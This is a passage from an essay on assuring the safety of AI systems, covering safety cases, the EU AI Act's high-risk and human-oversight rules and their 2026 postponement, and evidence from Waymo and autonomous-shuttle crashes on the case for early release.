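
### Why testing the shuttle is not enough

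Even a long test covers only a small part of what a system will meet in service, so supporters of proof before use also want to know how the maker built it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for much the same evidence as aviation's development assurance requires, and also want engineers to check that any code serving no requirement does no harm.

This evidence lets engineers infer more from each hour of testing. A year-long shuttle pilot in Las Vegas totaled 1,515 operating hours, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Autonomous shuttle collision blamed on human error*. Suppose that a shuttle runs that long without a dangerous failure. If engineers know nothing else about it, the odds that it will last another 1,515 hours without one are only about even. But if they are, say, 95 percent confident that it contains no dangerous faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it will probably run for about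 ten times as long, or 15,000 hours, without a failure.

The maker also doesn't have to prove everything at once. While only a few units are in service, it might need confidence for just the next 100,000 hours, which would take 10,000 hours of testing on top of the development evidence. The first year's experience can then support the case for a larger fleet in the second. This makes the view more practical than it may sound. But the calculation depends on good reasons to expect no faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that there may not be such reasons for learned components.

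A safety case also has to include the people who will run the system, as the Las Vegas pilot shows. On 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying passengers, a Navya shuttle met a truck backing into an alley. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the shuttle detected the truck 45 metres away, slowed down and stopped about 3 metres short of it. The truck kept reversing and hit the shuttle 11 seconds later. Nobody was hurt.

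The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. Its attendant could have moved it with a handheld controller, but it was stored in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin. According to the news story *Feds* (2019), he told investigators that he had considered switching to manual control but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the truck driver, who expected the shuttle to stop further back, but listed the attendant's inability to take control as a contributing cause.

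Keolis, the operator, had tested the shuttle for three weeks before the launch. More tests of the automatic driving would probably not have exposed the problem, because the vehicle stopped as its makers intended. The tests also needed to cover what the attendant would do if stopping was not enough. Keolis later told attendants to keep the controller at hand throughout each trip, a change that cost almost nothing. After the Columbus injury, NHTSA likewise looked beyond the automatic driving and examined "both vehicle technology and operations" (Insurance Journal, 2020).

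### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the fullest attempt to turn this view into legislation. A provider of a high-risk AI system must meet requirements before selling the system or putting it into service. The Act defines high-risk systems in two ways.

The EU AI Act defines high-risk AI in two ways. AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device or a lift for which EU safety law requires an outside check. It can also be high-risk because of how it is used. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Software that controls a city's water supply or ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk.

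The imaginary shuttle would mostly fall outside these rules, because the Act leaves the details for road vehicles, trains and aircraft to existing transport laws. The EU intends to update those laws with matching requirements "in due course", so the Act will apply to some of the most familiar safety-critical AI only indirectly.

The main duties of a provider are as follows.

| Article | What the provider must do |
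|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them and judge whether the rest are acceptable. Repeat this throughout the system's life |
| 10, data | Use training and test data that are relevant and representative enough for the intended use, and look for bias |
| 11, documentation | Write technical documents that demonstrate compliance, and keep them up to date |
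| 12, records | Make the system log events automatically |
| 13, instructions | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, where it may fail and how to use it |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| 15, performance | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 17, quality management | Run written procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring, and make staff accountable for them |

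Much of this resembles a safety case. Article 9 covers the search for hazards, and Article 17 covers evidence about how the provider works. But the Act does not require the provider to connect everything in a single argument with a top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby stress the difference between showing that someone measured something and showing that the result is useful. "We tested the system for security weaknesses" is a much weaker claim than "weaknesses of this kind are absent". A provider could complete every document on the list and still support only claims like the first.

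The Act also uses words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" where aviation rules use numbers. Such wording is hard to avoid in a law that covers both heart monitors and exam software, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions to the provider and the people who write technical standards.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must check that it meets the requirements. This check, called a conformity assessment, ends with a signed declaration and a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but changes the provider planned and assessed at the start do not count. Sometimes the assessment needs a "notified body", an independent organisation approved by a national authority.

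For the listed uses, the provider usually assesses its own system. No notified body takes part in seven of the eight areas. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider can still assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. For products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law. Many medical devices need assessment by a notified body, but some laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. A manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies standards or official specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

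If a system's use is on the list of high-risk uses, the provider may still conclude that the system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must record its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see them.

Self-assessment places the burden of proof on the maker but doesn't require it to convince anyone else. If the Dutch tax authority developed a model like its childcare one for its own use today, it would be both provider and deployer, and could probably approve the model itself despite its record of ignoring warnings. Regulators could still investigate, but no outside body would have to approve the model before it was used.

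### What changed in July 2026

None of the Act's high-risk requirements applies yet, so nobody can judge from experience whether they make AI safer. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

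The regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI does not qualify if it is used only to improve convenience, efficiency or performance in ways unrelated to safety. For example, a model that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, unlike one that detects a person in the doorway.

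A component still counts, whatever its intended purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, the scheduling model counts if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open, even if the provider calls the model a convenience. The narrowing may therefore be modest. But the provider makes the first judgement about what could go wrong, and a provider that overlooks a hazard may also misclassify the system.

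AI in machinery, including industrial robots, will no longer face the Act's requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must cover risk management, data and the other duties in the table, as well as monitoring and incident reporting after sale. People who want proof before use could welcome this, since the hazards of a robot arm differ from those of a credit score. But the machinery rules could turn out weaker, although the regulation calls for a consistent level of protection. The Commission can also relax particular duties for other products whose own laws already protect people equally well.

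The requirements will apply to systems already on the market by the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers a whole model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit by then can go on selling identical units. For example, a manufacturer that sells its first AI-guided surgical device in July 2028 could sell the same device for years without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

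This exemption spares companies from reassessing products that may have worked well for years. It also encourages providers to launch before the deadline and to avoid improvements large enough to count as significant. Software changes often, so many exemptions may end early, depending on how strictly regulators interpret "significant".

### Cost, missing standards and paperwork

The EU's lawmakers accept that compliance has been more burdensome than they expected. Much of the cost of a safety case is fixed, which hurts small companies most. A hypothetical €500,000 safety case would add €100,000 to the price of each shuttle for a company that sells five, but €1,000 for a company that sells 500. The EU now lets smaller companies submit simpler documents, but still requires the same level of protection from their systems.

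Updates add to the cost of proving safety. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, is hard to apply when a company changes its software continually. A maker that releases a new version every two weeks would have to review its safety case 26 times a year. Software can help by linking new evidence to the claims it supports. Guards can help more, because much of the old evidence remains valid if the safety of the shuttle rests on a braking system that an update does not touch. The maker has to repeat most of the work if safety rests on the learned component instead.

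Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that about 3,200 people die on German roads each year and that even 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. They conclude that such cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. But a rule that required a hundredfold improvement would keep cars that are ten times safer off the road, even though they would prevent about 2,900 deaths a year if they replaced every human driver in Germany.

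This is a strong objection to setting the target that high, but a weaker one to the burden of proof, because a regulator can require convincing evidence that a car is merely safer than a human driver. Without such evidence, nobody would know whether the car was ten times safer or slightly worse. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that less dangerous systems need less assurance, but admit it is hard to decide which parts of a full safety case a maker can leave out.

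The lack of standards is a more practical difficulty. EU product laws usually state broad goals and leave the detail to standards bodies. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised standards" is presumed to comply with the law. Late standards and delays in setting up national authorities were among the main reasons for postponing the AI Act's requirements. Without standards, a provider has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and two assessors may reach different answers. The National Academies observe that writing standards or regulations is slow, especially when countries try to agree on common ones.

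A safety case does not need all of this detail because the maker argues from the hazards of its own system. Bloomfield and Rushby write that other industries moved from standards and codes of practice to assurance cases after "hard-won experience" showed that general rules miss particular dangers. The case itself can also be written to a standard, such as UL 4600 for autonomous products, which calls for evidence and reasoning behind each safety claim without prescribing one design.

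The EU responded to the missing standards by delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, and companies can keep selling these systems in the meantime. That is hard to reconcile with the principle behind the Act. If makers must prove safety first, a lack of agreed ways to prove it is a reason to hold back the riskiest systems. Existing product safety and liability laws still apply, but the EU had considered them insufficient for high-risk AI.

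The last objection is that a safety case can become paperwork that replaces safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the case as a form to complete.

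The temptation is greatest when a company writes the case after it has finished the system, which *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) lists as one existing practice. By then a serious doubt is expensive to act on. A company can instead develop the case in stages alongside the design, starting with a preliminary version. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), from TU Braunschweig in Germany, extends this into service, with engineers still revising the argument while the vehicles are on the road. The paper also presents the case as preparation for possible liability claims, which gives a company a good reason to write one but may discourage it from recording doubts that a claimant's lawyer could quote.

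Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to have people argue against the case and look for doubts that would defeat it. In Las Vegas, a reviewer who asked the attendant to demonstrate an emergency manoeuvre would have found out where the controller was. The reviewer needs to know the system well, which favours the company's own engineers, but also needs the freedom to reject it. US aviation tries to get both by letting some of the manufacturers' own engineers act for the FAA. Bloomfield and Rushby think this has mostly worked, but concede that the scandal over Boeing's MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal 737 MAX crashes, showed how a company can gain too much influence over its checkers. For most of the AI Act's listed uses, the provider is the only party that has to approve the evidence before use.

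## The case for keeping a person in charge

A safety case covers only the hazards that someone thought of. Supporters of human oversight therefore want a person in charge while the system is running, whatever evidence the maker produced beforehand. The EU's AI Act requires both evidence before use and human oversight during use, with the oversight meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

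People notice problems that the designers did not foresee. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist who opens the record of an 85-year-old and sees the brain of a much younger person will suspect that someone has mixed up two patients. The tool might correctly report that the scan shows no bleeding and miss the mix-up.

People can also judge whether a result is fair. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report a common hope that people will be better than AI at applying social norms and handling unusual cases. For example, an official who reads a parent's whole file can see that one missing document is a poor reason to demand back a year's childcare allowance, though the Dutch scandal showed that officials may still demand it.

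Someone also has to answer for the outcome. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and an employer or a court can hold the doctor to account. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. One of them said that somebody had to be responsible for a grade, and "we can't say it is the AI".

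### Approving, monitoring and commanding

Human oversight can take at least three forms, which *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) calls "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command".

| Form | What the person does | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves or changes each decision before it takes effect | Slow decisions, few enough to examine properly | Delays urgent decisions |
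| On the loop | Watches the system run and intervenes if something goes wrong | Decisions too fast or numerous to approve, if trouble gives some warning | Long periods with nothing to do |
| In command | Decides whether, where and for what purpose to use the system, and can withdraw it | Any speed, including decisions too fast for a person to follow | Usually too late to help in an individual case |

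Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend choosing the type of oversight by risk, with a person in the loop for medium and high risks and on the loop for low ones. The time available for a decision matters just as much. A cancer treatment plan or a benefits claim usually leaves time for someone to approve each decision. An automated insulin pump adjusts doses day and night, so nobody could approve every dose, even though a serious overdose can kill. Instead, the wearer watches the glucose readings and can give a dose by hand or switch the automation off, while doctors review the settings every few months. If a car has half a second to brake in an emergency, a person cannot approve or correct the decision and can only decide beforehand where the car may drive.

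One product may need several forms of human oversight. Some scan-reading tools move suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist approves every report, but the tool sets the order of the list without anyone's approval. If it misses a bleed, that scan may wait behind less urgent ones, and the radiologist may spot the bleed too late to help the patient.

### Article 14, applied to a radiologist

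A scan-reading tool would normally count as high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow group of medical devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside the category. The requirements will start to apply to medical devices in August 2028.

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate" (current text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). The provider can build in the necessary features, tell the deployer what measures to take, or do both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the oversight of a tool that reads CT scans of the head, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding. This example helps to show what the five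 things would involve.

Overseers must first be able to understand the system's limits and detect unexpected behaviour. The radiologist needs to know that the tool does worse when a patient moved during the scan or has had brain surgery, and that harmless calcium deposits can cause errors. Detecting a change in its behaviour is harder. If a new scanner made the tool miss two bleeds in ten rather than one, a radiologist who sees a few bleeds a week probably couldn't tell.

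The Act also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Being aware of a bias is much easier than resisting it. A hospital could help by hiding the AI tool's answer until the radiologist has recorded a first impression, although Sterz and colleagues note that people tend to like a system less when it makes them think first. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the Act names this one bias but omits tiredness and motivation.

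To interpret the tool's output correctly, a radiologist has to consider how common bleeds are among the patients being scanned. Suppose the tool flags 95 percent of scans with a bleed and 5 percent of scans without one (invented figures). In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, it flags 95 of these and 45 of the other 900, so about two flags in three are right. In a clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, it flags nine or ten of these and about 50 others, so only about one flag in six is right. A radiologist who works in both places has to give a flag less weight in the clinic than in the emergency department.

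The fourth ability is to disregard, override or reverse the output, or to decide not to use the system at all. The radiologist can do this by writing a different report. But if the hospital requires a written explanation only for disagreements, agreeing is easier. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to have trouble justifying an override may not make one, even when they should.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state. A factory robot may have a red button for this. Switching off the scan tool returns every scan to the ordinary queue, which is safe only if the hospital has enough radiologists to reach the urgent ones in time.

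The list mentions the system's output but not its input. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers may need to understand both. For example, a radiologist could understand a tool's report of a low probability of bleeding and still be misled if the tool had received only half the scan.

### The deployer's duty under Article 26

A provider can supply all these features to a hospital that has nobody suitable to use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

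For the scan tool, competence means being able to read a head scan without help. A junior doctor covering the night shift may not qualify. Training should cover this tool's mistakes, ideally with practice on scans it got wrong. The radiologist needs authority to overrule it without asking a manager, and someone senior needs authority to withdraw it from the whole department. Support could include a colleague to consult and enough time to read each scan.

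The hospital must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and could use them to check whether its radiologists ever disagree with the tool.

In July 2026 the European Union softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee a particular level. Article 26 still sets stricter requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

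The EU AI Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on how many scans one person may oversee in an hour. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to enforce the oversight requirement. This is a little unfair, since the Act makes the deployer choose the overseer and lists what that person needs. But a hospital could name a well-qualified radiologist, give her far too much work and still appear to comply. Compliance will depend largely on whether regulators read the Act's phrase "necessary support" to include time.

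These rules may never apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, but they failed to get this in the May negotiations, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026) by their trade association, MedTech Europe. The Commission's separate proposal for new medical device rules could still give it to them. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the proposal would stop the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to AI devices. The European Parliament is due to vote on it in December 2026, as Redacción Médica reports in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

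### What an effective overseer needs

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word. Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work provides none, and neither does a right to object in an office that ignores objections.
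- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. This does not require perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who has not slept may be unable to, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to do harm.

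The conditions help explain why oversight fails. Sandra Palmen, the legal adviser whose warning the Dutch tax authority ignored, lacked causal power. The attendant on the Las Vegas shuttle also lacked it because the controller was out of reach. More training would not have helped either of them much.

Articles 14 and 26 cover the first two conditions fairly well and self-control partly. They contain little about intentions, because the law mostly regulates what people do. Fines give companies a reason to comply, but they cannot make a bored employee care about reviewing scans carefully.

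Gaube and 19 colleagues build on these conditions. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's signature on every report would not be enough to show that oversight works. At a minimum, a person should be able to take over when the system fails. A more demanding aim is for the person to catch the system's mistakes. The most ambitious aim is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone, which also requires the person to leave correct outputs unchanged.

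Their main addition is to spread oversight across three layers. The radiologist handles individual scans in real time. Senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns every week or month, and can restrict the tool or have it retrained. Compliance officers and regulators check that the hospital and the supplier meet their legal duties. The second layer could catch the problem with the new scanner, because a department can see changes that one radiologist cannot by pooling hundreds of scans.

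At each layer, the framework covers whether the right information reaches the overseers, whether they can pick it out and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to act, and whether a useful action is available at that moment. When the group applied these questions to an AI hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Adding people can therefore weaken oversight if nobody has divided the work. The AI Act partly addresses this where it requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, because each must verify it separately. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

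### Work design, time and staffing

Whether these conditions hold depends heavily on ordinary decisions about how work is organised. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to oversee the marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most started by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and several said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant instead looked for students the AI might wrongly fail, and had a better experience.

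The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Two of them left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test because it would draw people back into marking everything. Faas and colleagues conclude that overseers need a clear role, a task that seems worth doing and tolerable demands. The study had 12 participants and did not measure how many errors they caught. It is therefore evidence about how oversight feels rather than how well it works, though the feelings matter if bored people stop looking carefully.

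Staffing can undo a good design without anyone changing the software. Imagine that a careful reading of a head scan takes six minutes, so one radiologist can read 80 in an eight-hour shift. The hospital installs the AI tool and raises the target to 120. If she gives some scans a full reading and spends only two minutes on the rest, the numbers have to satisfy:

6 × full readings + 2 × quick looks = 480 minutes, with 120 scans in total

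She has time to read 60 of the 120 scans fully and give the other 60 a quick look. Suppose the tool flags 20 scans and she reads all of those fully. She then has time to fully read 40 of the 100 unflagged scans, which include any bleed the tool missed. If she can't tell which of the 100 need more attention, a missed bleed has a 60 percent chance of getting only a quick look, even though she has every ability that Article 14 lists.

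The tool could help by choosing which scans she reads in full. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system gives a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The system decides alone if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. This would save a lot of time, but when the system gives a single wrong answer, nobody checks it.

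Overseers may also have conflicting duties. A radiologist whose employer judges her by the number of reports she finishes has a reason to accept the tool's answer quickly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both recruit the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the manager can correct the unfairness only by interviewing people who look weaker on paper.

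Over several years, a hospital can also run short of people able to oversee its AI. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI may erode the skill needed to supervise it. If trainee radiologists always see the tool's answer first, fewer may learn to read scans without it, so the hospital would have to set aside time for unaided reading. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and now hire them back as contractors to supervise it. These contractors may know the work very well, but they probably have less power to stop the system than they had as managers.

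### Responsibility without the power to prevent harm

Critics object that the person overseeing an AI may be little more than the "liability sink" that Adelard warns about. Gaube and colleagues describe people who have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the related idea of a "moral crumple zone", named after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. They note that if doctors involve patients in checking an AI's advice, the patients could be blamed too.

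The policy scholar Ben Green argues that people are unable to do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. He would make institutions responsible for oversight instead of relying mainly on individuals, and would want evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule depends on their oversight.

Supporters reply that this is an argument for better design. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, a person is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, the first three of their conditions. A radiologist with no time to look is therefore not morally responsible for the bleed she misses, even if the hospital named her the overseer. The managers who set the target may well be responsible. People seem to feel something similar. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw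 a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash.

Better design is sometimes cheap, as it was for the shuttle. The overworked radiologist needs a lower workload target, which costs more but requires no new technology. Sterz and colleagues caution critics against rejecting oversight, and lawmakers against requiring it, before establishing what makes it effective.

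I think the reply succeeds where a workable design exists, but some systems may not have one. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before use. A person can still decide whether to run such a system, but its maker should not count on someone to catch its mistakes as they happen. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable here. A provider that relies on an overseer should have to show that a person can do the job, as the FAA already expects of an aircraft maker that relies on a pilot's action.

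## The case for releasing early, watching closely and correcting

Overworked radiologists miss bleeds in hospitals without AI, and human drivers kill people every day. Supporters of early release count such deaths among the harms of caution. Regulators have less to fear from delay than from approving a dangerous system, because investigators can name the people a dangerous system killed but not those who died because a safer one arrived five years late. Supporters would therefore let a company release a system once there is reasonable evidence that it improves on existing practice. The company would start small, measure what happens, correct the faults and expand only if the results are good.

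Some faults also appear only in real use. The UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the MHRA, runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies try out medical AI under supervision. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled testing alone does not adequately reproduce real-world performance. Outside medicine, Waymo learned how badly its cars' requests could overload its staff only during the blackout across much of San Francisco. That fault could have been foreseen, though, since Smith had already warned about overwhelmed remote assistants.

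### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US research institute RAND compared a policy that allows driverless cars on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average American driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Nobody knew how well the cars would perform or how much people would use them, so Kalra and Groves estimated road deaths under hundreds of possible futures. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the difference as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

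A much simpler model with invented numbers shows where such large differences come from. Suppose 40,000 people would die on a country's roads each year if humans did all the driving. Driverless cars take over 1 percent of the driving in their first year on sale and another 1 percent each year after that. Today the cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers. Whether or not anyone uses them, they improve by 8 percentage points a year until they are 90 percent safer in year 11.

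| Invented policy | Lives saved in 10 years | Lives saved in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | About 13,000 | About 160,000 |
| Wait until year 11 | 0 | About 76,000 |
| Release now, but a scandal halts use from year 4 to year 20 | About 500 | About 20,000 |

The early policy saves only 40 lives in its first year. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the head start, because by year 11 the cars are both much safer and ten years further into replacing human drivers. If the cars learn faster on real roads, the advantage is even larger.

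The last row shows the main weakness of the argument. If a bad early crash turns the public against the technology for long enough, releasing too soon leads to more deaths than waiting. Individual companies have suffered such setbacks. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note that two crashes were enough to shut down the programmes at Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian, and Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged one. Supporters of early release therefore have their own reasons to want strict limits on the first vehicles.

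### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Kalra and Groves had to guess how safe driverless cars would be, but one company now has a substantial record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small number and could partly reflect luck, but even nine crashes would be a reduction of about 85 percent.

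The company has an interest in these results, but outside researchers have found something similar. Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must tell the federal government about minor bumps that human drivers would never report to the police, so the researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

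| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo against humans | 0.67 against 3.77 | 0.28 against 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| The same in San Francisco | 0.67 against 6.71 | 0.31 against 1.27 |
| Reduction | 90% | 76% |

The overall reductions agree closely, but they are based on different estimates of the rate for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is five times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and make no such adjustments. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars look much safer than human drivers either way, but a less safe fleet could look better or worse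 than human drivers depending on which benchmark its owner chose.

Insurance claims provide a third check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers generally and 90 percent fewer than for people driving the newest cars. The second comparison partly addresses the concern that Waymo's advantage comes from its modern vehicles.

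Critics have several good objections to the record. One is that many of the cars were empty. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so those taxis had no occupants who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious driverless crashes, most of them Waymo's, with human drivers' crashes. People were hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the first figure to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. They do not explain away Waymo's overall result, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent, and that measure depends much less on who is on board.

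Another problem is that the operators write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang had an AI model sort these accounts and checked its results against separate records of which part of each vehicle made contact. In 26 cases the records indicated that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Teoh and colleagues also relied on these accounts, though they counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, regardless of the account. When Jang used the contact records instead, driverless vehicles were still far less likely than human drivers to be the ones running into the car in front.

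The evidence is weakest on deaths. In the data Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have about one in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Waymo's newer figures cover more miles but combine deaths with serious injuries. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Nor do they apply to other companies, most of which publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

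Streetsblog (2026) objects that human drivers are too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues accept part of this, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Beating that average shows that the taxis reduce harm compared with today's traffic, which is the comparison that matters for judging the harm caused by delaying their release, but it does not show that they are as safe as they could reasonably be. An excellent average can also hide a specific weakness, such as the one behind Waymo's recall over stopped school buses.

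The combined evidence makes it very likely that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in the cities where they have driven most. Their reduction in injuries has already passed the 75 percent mark that Kalra and Groves treated as the cautious option. Waymo estimated in an earlier update that, at 4 million miles a week, it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, suspending the service for a year would lead to about 45 more of these crashes.

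### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large Chevrolet ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

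Whether a human driver would have done better depends on the driver. Suppose the girl came into view 6 metres ahead of the car, and that braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, whoever is driving. These figures and the reaction times below are invented.

| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 17 mph | 0.3 seconds | Hits her at about 5 mph |
| Attentive person | 17 mph | 1 second | Hits her at 17 mph, before the brakes take effect |
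| Attentive person who slowed down near the queue | 10 mph | 1 second | Stops just in time |

The computer does much better than a person driving at the same speed and worse than a person who expected children to run out. Waymo often compares its software with an imaginary driver who is sober and looking at the danger, but the result depends on how fast one assumes that driver would approach a school at drop-off time. The NTSB has not yet said what it thinks caused the collision.

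A crash rate avoids this problem by comparing thousands of ordinary drivers with thousands of ordinary trips. Waymo counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers, and the Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven. But the company cannot learn from the rate whether its cars should slow down beside a queue of parents. Investigators have to examine individual cases to find that out, even when the average is good.

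### Self-certification and recall

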